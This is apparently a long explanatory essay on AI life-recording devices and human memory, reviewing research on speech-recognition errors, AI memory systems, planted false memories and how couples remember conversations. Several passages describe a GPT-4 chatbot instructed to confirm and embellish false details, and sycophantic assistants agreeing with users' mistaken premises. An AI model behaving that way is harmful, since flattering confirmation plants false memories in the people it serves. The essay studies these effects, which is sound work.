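Engineers measure transcription by the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. It is a few per cent for clear speech into a phone and much higher in a room full of people. In 2018 CHiME, a contest for speech-recognition researchers, used recordings of dinner parties, and the best system had an error rate of about 46 per cent with microphones across the room. Software has improved a great deal since then, and a wristband is much closer to its owner's mouth than those microphones were. It may be no closer to anyone else's, though, so Tom's recorder probably transcribes his words more accurately than Anna's.

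The diarisation error rate is the share of speaking time that speaker-labelling software misses, invents or gives to the wrong person. The developers of pyannote, a widely used open-source tool, published rates for its 2023 version that ranged from about 8 per cent on French television programmes to 50 per cent on film clips, with recorded meetings at around 20 per cent. Newer software does better, but a single rate can hardly describe the accuracy of a device that goes from an office to a bus to a kitchen on the same day.

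Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario*, set out to test AI memory on more than 300 hours of real recordings from six people who had worn smart glasses for a week. Much of the material contained little conversation, and speech-recognition software handled wind, traffic, appliances and overlapping voices so badly that the researchers gave up on transcribing it. Instead, they had a language model write plausible conversations from summaries of the video. They published no error rate for the speech recognition, but it was presumably high.

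For a longer test, they simulated a year in the life of an invented man, with conversations among his family, friends and colleagues. They stored the text in four kinds of AI memory and asked 1,717 questions, each at the point in the year when the answer became available. The table gives the share of correct answers with the stronger of the two main language models they used.

| System | What it stores | Multiple choice | Open questions | Open questions about time |
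|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | The conversations themselves | 75% | 46% | 37% |
| A-Mem | The conversations, with tags and links | 75% | 50% | 37% |
| MemOS | Summaries, at about 62% of the original length | 70% | 40% | 23% |
| Mem0 | Short statements of fact, at about 35% | 63% | 20% | 15% |

Guessing would score 25 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. Systems that kept the original words did best, and the one that condensed them most did worst. Siri Recap cuts a transcript to less than half its length before summarising it, so in this respect it is closer to Mem0 than to plain search. All four systems became less accurate as the year went on and the store grew.

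These scores can't serve as error rates for the products on sale. The conversations were clean text with no misheard words, which made the test too easy. It may also have been too hard, because the researchers made the open questions by removing the options from multiple-choice ones, which probably left some of them vague. Stronger language models did better, and the best models of late 2026 are stronger than those in the test. The scores also count only correct answers, so they don't distinguish invented answers, the only kind that could give Tom a false memory, from admissions that the system had found nothing.

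Updating a record can introduce errors. Mem0 revises its stored facts as new conversations arrive. Zheng and colleagues selected questions that it had answered correctly at the time but got wrong at the end of the year. Even when they restricted the search to older memories and let it fetch five times as many, it recovered only 35 per cent of those answers, probably because later facts had overwritten the rest. If Anna makes an offer on Sunday and withdraws it a week later, such a system might keep only the withdrawal. It would then be right about Anna's current plans but wrong about what happened that Sunday.

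### A word added to the list

People tend to trust lists they typed themselves, even after someone has secretly changed them. Tom, who did not write his own summary, might be expected to treat it with some caution. *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, a 2019 paper by Risko, Kelly and colleagues, describes three experiments in which the researchers secretly changed lists that participants had typed.

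Students at the University of Waterloo in Canada listened to about twenty unrelated words, four seconds apart, and typed each into a computer file. The screen went dark while they counted backwards in sevens for thirty seconds. They then got the file back, wrote down the words they had heard and rated how confident they were about each. The first three rounds ran without interference, which gave the students reason to trust the file. During the fourth round of counting, a researcher behind a partition added a word to the file.

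All 72 students in the first experiment wrote down the added word. When the researchers had put it in the middle of the list, students were on average 79 per cent confident that they had heard it, compared with 89 per cent for words they had heard. When it was at the top, average confidence was 46 per cent, and 17 of the 36 students in that group wrote the word down but had zero confidence that they had heard it. Few students brought up the added word. When asked whether anything had stood out in the last list, 86 per cent of those with the word in the middle showed no sign of having noticed it. When the researchers admitted that they might have added a word and asked which one, only 28 per cent of this group picked it out.

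The other two experiments are more relevant to Tom's memory, because the students later took a surprise test without the file. They had to say whether each word had been on the final list as they originally heard it. In the larger experiment, 120 students said yes to 70 per cent of the words they had heard on that list and to 4 per cent of new words. They said yes to the added word 48 per cent of the time. Those who had accepted it with the file in front of them were about twice as likely to accept it afterwards as those who had not.

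That gap between 4 and 48 per cent overstates how much the file changed their memories. The students had seen the added word on the screen a few minutes earlier, so it was bound to feel more familiar than a new one. Words from the previous list are a fairer comparison because they were also familiar, and students wrongly placed 35 per cent of them on the final list. The error rate for the added word was 13 points higher, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Much of the effect therefore looks like ordinary source confusion.

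Tom is in a worse position than the students in one way. The students had heard the real words less than two minutes before, and the added word was unrelated to the others. Risko and colleagues argue that people would be easier to mislead after months or years, when they remember less to compare with the file.

### When people doubt the file

The same laboratory then tested whether people become more careful once they know that someone has tampered with a file. In *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021) again added a word in the fourth round. They then told people which word it was, asked whether they had noticed it, and added another in a fifth round.

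In a small experiment with 32 students, 94 per cent accepted the first added word and 72 per cent the second. The researchers repeated the test online with 160 people, who had to type out every word they believed they had been shown. Among those who learned of the first addition, the share who included the added word fell from 78 to 41 per cent. Among those who learned nothing, it fell from 65 to 58 per cent. The news made little difference to how many real words people typed, so they had become better at spotting the false word instead of distrusting the whole file. (People typed nearly all the real words anyway, so the test could have missed a small improvement in those.)

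Even among wary participants, four in ten accepted an added word in a file that they knew the researchers had altered minutes earlier. People also seem to overestimate how well they notice such changes. Of those who learned about the first addition, 40 per cent claimed to have noticed it, although 78 per cent had typed the word out as genuine. At least 18 per cent must therefore have done both.

In a last experiment, also with 160 people, the researchers told half of them before the final list that they would not have the file during the test. They got it anyway, with a word added. Of this group, 44 per cent accepted the added word, against 66 per cent of those who had expected to have the file, and the group that had not expected it was also better at identifying the added word afterwards. Pereira and colleagues think that people who can't count on a file put more effort into learning the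 list, so they have a better memory to check the file against. They also raise the possibility that the unexpected return of the file made people suspicious.

In the screenshot experiments, giving people more reason to rely on their phones hardly changed how much they forgot. Here, expecting to have the file did seem to leave people more open to its errors. If effort is the explanation, AI recorders may have the same effect, because their owners have that expectation all day.

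The protection also depended on a fresh memory, because a warning can prompt people to check a record against their memory only if they still remember the event. By December, Tom might read that summaries sometimes drop conditions, believe it, and still not know whether Anna's offer had one.

### A balloon ride that never took place

People can be misled about their own lives as well as about things that matter little to them, such as words in a list. The best-known test of this used doctored photographs. In 2002 Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry, Don Read and Stephen Lindsay asked relatives of 20 adults for childhood snapshots of them. They pasted part of one snapshot into a picture of a hot-air balloon so that the person appeared to be riding in the basket. The family had confirmed that the person had never taken such a flight. The researchers interviewed each person three times over one to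 two weeks about the balloon ride and about events from real photographs, and had them try to picture whatever they could not recall. By the end, half of the 20 had a complete or partial memory of the flight.

The photograph was one of several influences on what people remembered. An interviewer treated it as genuine, it seemed to come from the family, and people spent days trying to imagine the scene. The experiment had no comparison group, so the researchers couldn't tell how much the picture had contributed. Garry and Wade investigated this in 2005 by giving some people the false photograph and others a short written description of the ride. The description produced more false memories. Garry and Wade suggested that a photograph fixes details that people might reject, whereas a text leaves them free to supply their own.

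*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) cites a pooled analysis of eight experiments in which researchers tried to plant false memories in a total of 423 people. About 30 per cent formed one, and another 23 per cent accepted the event to some degree. The rate of false memories rose to 46 per cent when the suggestion contained details of the person's own life, the person had to imagine the event, and there was no photograph of it. A recorder's text summary also describes the owner's own life and usually has no picture of the event, but it rarely comes with an interviewer who keeps asking the owner to imagine what it describes.

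Accurate pictures can also support a false story. In 2004 Lindsay and colleagues asked 45 students to remember events from primary school, including an invented one in which they had put slime in the teacher's desk. About half the students also received their real class photograph from that year, which did not show the prank. They reported false memories of the prank far more often than the others did. If a device that keeps both images and text, such as the Looki L1, attached a genuine clip of Tom and Anna at the sink to a mistaken summary of what they said, the clip might make the mistake more convincing.

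Daniel Schacter and his colleagues showed in 1997 that photographs can add events to a memory of something recent. People watched a video of everyday activities and later looked at photographs, some of which showed activities that were not in the video. Older adults were especially likely to say afterwards that they had seen those activities in the video. In the later museum study by Peggy St. Jacques and Schacter, by contrast, reviewing pictures changed older people's memories less than younger people's. The effect of age may therefore depend on whether people are remembering a video or their own day.

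### Chatbots as interviewers

Because an AI recorder answers questions, using one can become something like an interview. Elizabeth Loftus, whose stop-sign experiment began much of this research, worked with a group at the MIT Media Lab on three experiments about how conversations with an AI, or pictures altered by one, affect memory.

In an experiment by Chan and colleagues, 200 people watched a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery, then played Pac-Man for the same length of time. One group then answered no questions. The other three groups answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which included a false detail, such as a car when the robbers had come on foot. One of these groups answered an online survey, another answered a chatbot that read out a script, and the third answered a chatbot running GPT-4 that also commented on their answers. After another short game,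 everyone answered questions about what they had seen, and nearly all did so again a week later. The table shows how often they said yes to the five false details.

| What happened between the video and the test | Same session | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey with misleading questions | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with the same questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot that commented on the answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

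The scripted chatbot did not reliably mislead people more than the survey did, so the chat format added little. The GPT-4 chatbot's comments on people's answers made the difference. The researchers had instructed it to confirm answers that agreed with the false details, often with embellishment. When one person accepted that there had been a car, the chatbot praised their attention and explained what the camera might have captured of it. When another was unsure that any robber had a tattoo, it replied, "Your response does not coincide with the records we have." That person later reported having seen a tattoo.

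Chan and colleagues emphasise that the false memories from the GPT-4 chatbot were as common after a week as on the day. But the group that had answered no questions nearly doubled its errors over the week, probably because the first memory test had suggested cars and tattoos to them. The ratio of the GPT-4 group's errors to this group's therefore fell from more than three to 1.8, which is still a large difference. This is the only one of the three MIT experiments that measured anything after more than a few minutes.

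In a second experiment, reported in *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) gave 200 Americans two minutes to look through 24 photographs of scenes such as a wedding, a politician's handshake and a view from a trip. After playing Pac-Man for two minutes, each person saw one of four versions of the set. One version was unchanged, and in another AI had altered half the pictures, for instance by removing a smile or adding a military vehicle. The other two versions consisted of five-second videos that software had made from the original or the altered pictures.

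People were tested immediately afterwards on the original photographs. On the 12 critical pictures, those who had seen the unchanged set answered 19 per cent of the questions wrongly, compared with 31 per cent for altered pictures and 39 per cent for videos made from them. The error rate for videos of the original pictures was 24 per cent, which did not differ reliably from the rate for the unchanged set. People were also somewhat more confident in their errors after seeing altered videos.

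The altered pictures may have misled people partly because they saw both versions within minutes and confused which came first. The researchers told them that the new set was "filtered" and labelled the pictures as enhanced, but the altered ones still misled people. Every group saw such a label, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped.

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, recruited 180 people to read a short article about an election in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some people then read an AI summary of the article or discussed it with a chatbot, while a comparison group did neither. Half the summaries and half the chatbots mixed in false points. Everyone then answered 15 questions about what the article had said, five of them about the false points. Those who had talked to the misleading chatbot made the most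 errors and correctly remembered the fewest real points. These details come from Hedrih (2026), *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*.

The misleading summary is the closest thing in the three experiments to what Tom reads. According to the paper's abstract, it increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance, with 36 people in each group. Both could be true if the average rose but the difference was not statistically reliable. A reasonable interpretation is that reading one wrong summary once does a little harm, too little for a study of this size to measure well, and that discussing it with a chatbot that repeats the error does more.

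None of the three experiments compared an AI with a human interviewer, so they do not support the MIT Media Lab's description of them together as evidence of AI's "unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". Chan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a social robot that gave people false information influenced them about as much as a person did. In 1978, Loftus obtained a large effect with a single sentence on paper. A more defensible claim is that software can mislead people in the ways that interviewers and questionnaires do, and can do so in private, at any hour and for millions of people at once.

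### Editing one's own photographs

In all of these experiments, somebody else altered the record, but people also alter their own. Phone software can now add sunshine, remove strangers or change a facial expression on request. In *I'm happy even though it's not real* (Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026), 12 people in Australia each brought three photographs they cared about, from about one, five and ten years earlier, edited them with a generative AI tool and then talked about the results.

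Most people edited their pictures to match how the day had felt, which the researchers call "felt memory", and not to deceive anyone. One woman remembered a day as unbearably hot, so she added sunshine to a photograph that looked overcast. People scored the edited pictures for realness from 1 to 5, where 3 meant as real as the original. The few changes to the weather averaged 4.75, so people found these pictures more real than the original photographs. They were much stricter about faces, and one said that a changed face was like looking at another person.

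Some edits may have brought a photograph closer to what the person experienced, because a camera accurately records one instant, which may not be the one the person remembers. One woman had the tool tidy up a row of "Happy Birthday" balloons that had started to come down by the time the photograph was taken. She said they had been intact when she first opened the door.

Eight of the 12 participants worried that the edits to their photographs could change their memories. One woman had swapped hats with a friend on a trip, and she had the tool put her own hat back on her in the photograph. The result was so convincing that she realised she might forget the swap in a few years. Another edit, meant to remove a crowd, also removed a pier from which the photograph's owner could tell where it was taken.

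The study did not test anyone's memory, so these are only fears. All 12 people also said that editing had brought back details or associations, but spending an hour with old photographs might have done that without any editing. To test the effect of editing, researchers would need to contact the same people after a year or two, ask about the day in each photograph, and compare their answers for pictures they had edited with their answers for ones they had only looked at. They would probably find more distortion for small changes, such as the hat, than for the symbolic tree root that one person added to represent a difficult time in her life, because nobody is likely to remember the root as real.

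When someone edits a record to fit a memory, the record can no longer correct that memory. Suppose Tom notices that the software's summary is missing something and types in what he remembers, "Anna promised to take Friday off." The software stores his recollection alongside its own notes, in the same style. Two years later, he or Anna could easily mistake it for evidence that supports him.

### Mistakes that nobody planted

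No known study has tested how unintentional errors in AI summaries affect the memories of the people who read them. In the experiments on false records, researchers chose the errors, and most used word lists, a stranger's robbery or an article about drug development. The false balloon ride was supposed to have happened to the participants themselves, but in childhood, which most people remember poorly. Memories of a conversation from last month that someone cared about should be harder to distort, but how much harder is unknown.

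Accidental errors would be less harmful than planted ones in some respects. A researcher picks a detail that people are unlikely to have noticed, makes sure they see the false version, and then asks about it. A recorder's mistakes are scattered over everything it stores, and many concern things nobody will ever ask about. Some are also absurd enough to notice, as when a transcript has Anna taking "fried eggs off". But summarising tends to remove this warning. A language model that receives a garbled passage will often write a fluent, plausible sentence, so the remaining errors are the ones the owner is least able to spot.

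An assistant may also reinforce false memories by accident, as the GPT-4 chatbot did on instruction. Language models tend to agree with the people they talk to, which researchers call sycophancy, and Chan and colleagues think this contributed to their results. If Tom asks, "Didn't Anna promise to take that Friday off?", his question already contains the false detail, and an assistant that replies "Yes, and she seemed happy to" confirms the error and embellishes it. Comments of this kind caused most of the additional false memories in the robbery experiment, so an owner who talks to the archive may be at more risk than one who only reads it.

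A recorder can also prevent false memories as well as create them. Suppose that Tom reads ten lines of summary a day, or 3,650 a year, and that 2 per cent of them are wrong. If he comes to remember a quarter of those 73 wrong lines as true, he gains about 18 false memories a year. Now suppose that without the recorder he would have misremembered 5 per cent of the same 3,650 facts, and that reading the summaries corrects half of those mistakes. The recorder has then removed about 91 errors and added 18. These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. The experiments tested mainly details that researchers had made false, so we can't tell from them whether a recorder prevents more false memories than it creates.

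A recorder could make Tom more accurate about most of his year but less accurate about the few sentences that he and Anna argue about, so it might not help them very much. Summaries drop the hedges and conditions that show whether a promise was firm, and couples are more likely to quarrel over that than over the name of a restaurant.

Researchers could measure this with existing devices. They would ask a few hundred people to wear a recorder for a month, with the consent of those they live with, and would keep the audio themselves. Half the wearers would read their summaries each evening, and half would never see them. The researchers would then check the summaries against the audio to find the software's errors. If each person's summaries ran to 300 lines and 2 per cent were wrong, 200 people would yield about 1,200 errors that nobody had planted. Some weeks later, without access to the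 archive, everyone would answer questions about those moments and about a sample that the software had summarised correctly. The readers should do better than the others where the summaries were right. If they did much worse where the summaries were wrong, and were just as confident, then people in Tom's position would be learning their recorder's mistakes.

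## Studies of people who remember the same event differently

Even if Tom had not recorded that Sunday's conversation, he and Anna could honestly disagree in December about whether she had promised to take the Friday off. A machine summary that omits the "if" from what she said makes Tom's account less accurate only if he would have remembered the "if" without it. Judging a machine record therefore requires knowing how well two people remember a conversation without one. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly by recording conversations and checking people's memories against the recordings.

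### How much of a conversation people keep

In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) brought young adults into a laboratory in groups of three. Two talked for five minutes while the third played chess against a computer within earshot, and they rotated until every pair had talked. After watching a 20-minute film about astrophysics, they took a surprise memory test. Each person had ten minutes per conversation to write down everything that was said, word for word where possible, and who said it.

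The researchers divided the conversations into "idea units", the smallest pieces that mean something on their own, such as "a couple weeks ago". Five minutes of talk contained about 221 units. People recalled the gist of 30 per cent of the ideas they had voiced and 23 per cent of their partner's. The chess players recalled 12 per cent.

The two people in each conversation also remembered different parts of it. Twenty minutes after it ended, both recalled the same 12 per cent of the ideas, only one recalled another 30 per cent, and neither recalled the rest. Of the ideas that at least one of them recalled, both recalled only 28 per cent.

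After a week, partners' memories of a conversation have even less in common. In *MEMCONS* (2023), an earlier study from the same laboratory, 21 pairs held a conversation, and one person in each pair wrote a memo of it straight afterwards. A week later, both partners recalled the same detail only 4.7 per cent of the time. *Brown-Schmidt's study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation* (Somers, 2023) reports that the memos contained 24 per cent of the ideas and were 91 per cent accurate, and that a week later the writers recalled 18 per cent of the conversation and their partners 13 per cent.

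The writers also recalled 46 per cent of the ideas in their memos and only 9 per cent of the rest, which Somers takes as a sign that taking notes protects memory. But part of that gap must arise because people write down what they already remember. The difference between 18 and 13 per cent is a safer measure of the benefit, though even that may not apply to Tom, whose software does the writing for him.

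Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) reviewed the older experiments and put recall of a conversation, after minutes to weeks, at between 0 and 20 per cent of its ideas. Recall varies widely between people; in one study of 128 people, it ranged from none to 40 per cent five minutes after a short chat.

Most of what people recall is right. In the three-person experiment, 95 per cent of the recalled ideas matched something in the recording, excluding comments and inferences that people had added. Two accurate memories can still contradict each other, as when Tom remembers the offer and Anna remembers the condition.

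Some studies found many more errors. Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly reported in 1979 that only 56 per cent of the statements people attributed to their partner were accurate. Most often, people wrongly attributed to their partner things they had read beforehand or conclusions they had drawn that nobody had said aloud. "She'll take the Friday off" could easily be such a conclusion.

The case of John Dean, Richard Nixon's White House counsel, shows what this sort of memory is good for. In June 1973 Dean testified about his meetings with the president, and tape recordings of them later surfaced. Dean recalled Nixon saying on 13 March that "a million dollars is no problem". On the tape, Nixon says something similar on 21 March, in different words. In 1981 the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the testimony with two of the recorded conversations and judged Dean's memory distorted, self-serving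 and wrong in many details, but right about what had been going on. Being right about that matters a great deal in a criminal investigation, but it would help Tom and Anna less, because they agree about what was going on and are quarrelling over a detail.

The details may not be entirely lost. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin describe a 1984 experiment in which people could tell the exact words of a conversation from a paraphrase. They conclude that memory retains such details but people can hardly retrieve them without a very precise cue. A summary in the software's words is not precise enough to serve as that cue.

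### Remembering one's own part best

Ross and Sicoly mainly studied egocentric bias, the tendency to remember one's own contribution better and so to overestimate it. In one experiment, 37 married couples marked their own share of responsibility for various household matters. For most couples, the two shares added up to more than 100 percent. This held for causing arguments as well as for chores, so wanting to look good can't be the only explanation. People also remember more examples of what they did themselves.

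People usually show the same bias when they remember conversations. The table gives Brown-Schmidt and colleagues' figures for the share of ideas that people recalled from their own side and from their partner's.

| Study | Delay | Own ideas recalled | Partner's ideas recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benoit and Benoit | 7 minutes | 15% | 17% |
| Brown-Schmidt and colleagues | 20 minutes | 30% | 23% |
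| Ross and Sicoly | 3 to 4 days | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| *MEMCONS* | 1 week | 16.7% | 12.7% |

The rows don't form a forgetting curve, because the conversations and the scoring differed. The first row and a few other studies also show no advantage for remembering one's own words. One suggested reason is that people in a get-to-know-you chat think their own remarks are too trivial to write down. Where the advantage does appear, it is probably because producing a sentence fixes it in memory better than hearing it does, and a listener is usually also preparing a reply. On this evidence, Anna is the better witness to her "if" and Tom to his reply.

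Two people may recall an event differently because they understood it differently at the time, as Ross, who taught at the University of Waterloo, points out in an article on the university's website. The article describes a couple who still disagree about two game machines a year after the husband bought them. The wife says she agreed to one, and the husband believes he told her "there was a chance" of two. Like Anna's offer, his remark was hedged, and the couple disagree about whether it counted as notice. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin add that someone who misremembers an inference as a statement may still correctly report what the speaker meant. A perfect transcript would show whether the husband said those words, but not what his wife should have understood by them.

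Ross also says that the person who lost an argument remembers it more clearly than the person who won, and that this is equally true of men and women. When the two next argue, the loser may still remember the earlier quarrel after the winner has forgotten it.

### Filming couples as they argue

Most of the people in these studies talked to strangers about unimportant things. Baker, Kane and Russell (2020), in *Romantic Partners' Working Memory Capacity Facilitates Relationship Problem Resolution*, studied 101 newly married couples discussing problems that mattered to them. They first tested each spouse's working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else. In one test, people solved sums while remembering a series of letters in order. Each spouse then named a problem that the other could help solve by behaving differently, and the couple discussed each problem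 for eight minutes. Afterwards, the researchers recorded the spouses in separate rooms as they tried to recall each other's statements. Four and eight months later, the spouses rated how serious the problems still were.

Spouses with better working memory recalled more of what their partner had said, and their problems eased more over the following months. Scientific American's *How Research on Working Memory Can Improve Your Romantic Relationship* reports that the link between working memory and progress became much weaker once the researchers statistically accounted for recall, as expected if working memory helps by improving recall. In Dolan (2019), *Working memory capacity appears to play an important role in problem-solving*, Baker explains that people can't stop doing something that annoys their partner if they have forgotten that it does. Baker also calls the evidence preliminary because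 it comes from a single study.

A company selling recorders could cite this result with some justification, because a device can store a complaint that a spouse forgets. If recall mattered in the study because of the information it provided, a recording could supply that information. But the spouses who recalled most may simply have been those who listened, and a partner can usually tell. Grysman, Baime and Cantor (2023), in *Listeners' Effects on Autobiographical Memory for Recent Events*, found that people who listened attentively to someone's account of an event remembered more of the conversation about four weeks later, and that the speakers had told them more. If Tom is only half listening, a recording would store Anna's words but wouldn't get her to say more.

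Jeffry Simpson, Steven Rholes and Heike Winterheld studied how well people remember their own behaviour in an argument. For *Attachment Working Models Twist Memories of Relationship Events* (2010), they filmed 148 student couples discussing two unresolved problems. Straight after each discussion, both partners rated how supportive and how emotionally distant they themselves had been. A week later, they rated themselves again from memory.

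The researchers had also measured attachment orientation, which is roughly what a person expects and wants from closeness. Avoidant people want independence and distance, while anxious people crave closeness and worry that they won't get it. Among those who had been visibly upset during the discussion, avoidant people later remembered being less supportive than they had first reported, and anxious people remembered being less distant. Less avoidant people remembered more support than they had reported. In each case, the memory had shifted toward the relationship the person wanted.

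However, the shifts depended on distress. Luchies, Wieselquist and colleagues point out in *Trust and Biased Memory of Transgressions in Romantic Relationships* that the trends ran the other way among calmer people. The first ratings weren't neutral either. Men gave their own supportiveness an average score of 52 and women gave theirs 53, while nine observers who scored the films on the same scale gave the men 39 and the women 35. The study is therefore good evidence that people's accounts of themselves change within a week, but weaker evidence that the later account is less accurate.

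### Trust and old offences

In 2013, Luchies and colleagues published four studies of how people remember being hurt. In one, 78 students in dating relationships kept a diary for two weeks. Whenever either partner upset the other, the students recorded it and rated how serious the offence was, how far the offender made amends and how far the other person forgave it. At the end, they recalled the number of incidents and the ratings without the diary.

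On average, the students remembered more offences than they had recorded, both their own and their partner's. Some of the extra offences may have been real, since the students estimated that they had written up only 91 per cent of incidents. They also remembered more amends and more forgiveness than the diaries showed. Trust accounted for much of the variation between people. Of two students with identical diaries, the one who trusted their partner more would tend to remember fewer and milder offences by that partner.

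An earlier study in the same paper comes closer to the situation of someone with a recorder. Over six months, 69 students reported every fortnight on anything upsetting their partner had done. Two weeks after each report, the researchers showed them their own description of the incident, word for word, and asked them to recall how they had rated it. Even with the description in front of them, students with high trust remembered having felt less betrayed and more forgiving than they had said at the time. People with an accurate transcript of a quarrel might likewise remember their feelings about it as kinder, or more resentful, than they were.

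### Memories that pass between partners

When couples discuss an event, one partner's mistake can become part of the other's memory. Lauren French, Maryanne Garry and Kazuo Mori tested this in 2008 with 32 pairs of people, some couples and some strangers. Each pair watched a film together through special glasses that showed each person a slightly different version. They then discussed some of the details and later took a memory test. People did worse on the details they had discussed, because they reported what their partner had seen instead of what they had seen themselves. Couples did this more than strangers.

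Trusting a partner's memory is usually sensible, because the partner was there, but the experimenters had arranged for it to be a mistake. Where both partners have seen the same thing, talking can remove errors. *Collaboration reduces the frequency of false memories in older and younger adults* (Ross, Spencer and colleagues, 2008) compared couples who remembered together with the pooled answers of people who had worked alone. The collaborating couples produced fewer correct memories, but also fewer false ones of their own making, and partners often helped each other discard mistakes. The two studies are compatible if talking spreads an error when the more persuasive partner holds it and removes it when the other partner knows better. Both would feel much the same to the couple. If Tom and Anna had talked the Friday over in October and settled on a version, their agreement in December would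 be little evidence that the version was right.

People can disagree about who an event happened to. In *Twins dispute memory ownership* (2001), Sheen, Kemp and Rubin gave 20 pairs of adult twins 45 words and asked for a memory to go with each. Most pairs produced at least one memory that both twins claimed. In one case, each twin remembered being sent home from school for wearing too short a skirt, though it had happened to only one of them. A second group of twins rated disputed memories as more vivid and more emotional than undisputed ones. Dull memories may seldom lead to disputes, but a twin can still relive an event intensely and be wrong about having been there. Siblings close in age and friends of the same sex also had such disputes, but less often.

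Forgetting may also spread within couples. *Couples share a unique form of contagious forgetting, new research suggests* (Petrova, 2025) describes work by Huan Zhang and colleagues in China on whether retrieval-induced forgetting can pass from a speaker to a listener. One partner practised recalling parts of a memory aloud while the other listened. Afterwards the listener had trouble recalling the related parts that the speaker had skipped. The effect appeared among the 20 couples but not among the 18 pairs of strangers.

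Eighteen pairs are too few to show that the effect does not occur in strangers, and some earlier studies had found it in them. In a further experiment, the team measured blood flow at the front of the brain and found that the speaker's and listener's signals matched more closely in couples than in strangers. The more closely a couple's signals matched, the more the listener forgot. Petrova's article treats this matching as the apparent mechanism, but it accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in forgetting, and close attention could produce both the matching and the forgetting.

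If the effect is real, it would work against any difference between partners' memories that an evening review on one partner's device might cause. When Tom retells the conversation about the Friday at dinner and leaves out his promise to ring the plumber, Anna may also find the promise harder to recall. Their memories would then be closer to agreement, but both might lack the promise.

### When two people remember better than one

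Strangers who recall a list of words together usually remember fewer than they would by working alone and pooling their answers, because they disrupt one another's way of searching their memory. In *We Remember, We Forget* (2011), Celia Harris and colleagues tested whether this holds for people with a shared past. They asked 12 older couples, first separately and then together, to recall word lists, personal lists and events from their lives. Some couples did worse together and others did better, depending partly on whether they had a joint strategy.

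The successful couples prompted each other, according to a digest of Harris's research in The Psychologist. For example, partners might trade prompts until they found the name of a musical that neither could recall alone. Couples who built on each other's contributions did better than those in which one partner was passive or critical. In a related experiment, reported in *Reaping what they sow*, Barnier, Priddis and colleagues found that 20 long-married couples gave more details of specific events together than apart, but no more off-topic material.

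In *Going episodic* (2017), long-married couples who recalled their trips in more detail named fewer of them. These studies mostly measured how much people recalled and had no recording of the holiday or the wedding to check it against. Some of the extra detail may be the kind that French's couples picked up from each other. Still, a spouse can notice a puzzled look and try a different prompt, which cues a memory better than presenting a finished sentence does.

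### What people do when someone denies their memory

Tom and Anna might not get as far as cueing each other. Alan Scoboria, a psychologist at the University of Windsor, studies what happens when one person tells another that a remembered event didn't happen, or didn't happen that way. His work starts from the observation that remembering an event is separate from believing it happened. In 2010 he, Giuliana Mazzoni and a colleague reported that about a fifth of a large sample had at least one vivid memory of something they no longer believed had happened. In later research, people most often said they had stopped believing because of what someone else told them.

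According to Scoboria, a person whose memory is challenged has to decide both what to believe and what to say, and the two can differ. The wife in the argument about the game machines says she often knows what she said but lets her husband "think what he thinks" so that they can move on, which an outsider would count as agreement.

A doctoral thesis from Scoboria's group tested the account with a survey of 285 people. Two further studies, one with interviews of 12 women and the other a survey of 115, looked at women whose partners had been aggressive towards them and whose memories of the aggression had been denied by the partner or by others. Wavering between belief and doubt was common in all three studies, and the results suggest that people waver more as the social consequences of standing by a memory get worse. The studies rely on people's reports of past disputes, with no way to establish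 who was right, but they show that people can give up a memory for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, such as fear or fatigue.

People also look for evidence, though not very carefully. Robert Nash, Kimberley Wade and colleagues found in 2017 that people who want to verify a doubtful memory prefer cheap and easy methods to reliable ones. Asking a recorder is about as cheap and easy as a check can be, so owners will probably use it whether or not it is reliable. (Some couples already keep a written journal for the purpose, as the wife with the game machines does.)

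### Whether kind memories do any good

The evidence that couples stay happy by forgetting, which would suggest that a machine record threatens them, is weaker than it looks. Luchies and colleagues list earlier studies that contradict one another. In one, people whose love had grown over two months remembered their initial love as stronger than they had reported at the time. In another, the people most in love underestimated how much they had loved their partner a year before, perhaps because it is pleasant to think that love is growing.

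Luchies and colleagues' own results are more consistent. In the six-month study, they measured trust at the start and the fortnightly memories afterwards, so the memories can't have produced that trust. The link between trust and memory also mostly held when they controlled for satisfaction, commitment, self-esteem and several other traits. One can fairly conclude that people who trust their partner will tend to remember the partner's offences more kindly later on. The researchers did not set out to test whether remembering kindly then makes a relationship happier or longer, which is the claim that would count against recorders.

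Even the part they tested has other possible explanations. A trusted partner may have apologised properly in the days after the first report, giving the student good reason to see the offence as smaller. The student's present opinion would then be right, even though they misremembered their first rating. The long-term results also come only from the 33 students who had reported an offence and were still with the same partner after six months. People who had broken up might have remembered very differently.

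Baker's newlyweds did better when they accurately remembered what a partner had asked for, whereas Luchies tested memory for how much an offence had hurt. The findings don't necessarily conflict, since a couple could do well by remembering requests and letting the hurt fade. A recorder keeps the words of both the request and the offence, and which of these recordings its owner goes back to may matter more than how complete the record is.

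The severity of the offence probably matters too. In 2008, James McNulty, Erin O'Mara and Benjamin Karney reported on newlyweds they had followed for several years. Thinking charitably about a spouse's faults went with steadier satisfaction in couples whose problems were minor, but with a steeper decline in couples whose problems were severe, apparently because the problems got worse. They studied how people explained and weighed their spouse's behaviour and did not test memory, so the parallel is only suggestive. Luchies and colleagues' diary instructions gave a forgotten phone call and flirting at a party as examples of offences, but for the women in Scoboria's group's research, a memory that grew kinder with time could have been a reason to stay with someone dangerous.

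## Experiments on bringing recordings and AI into disputes

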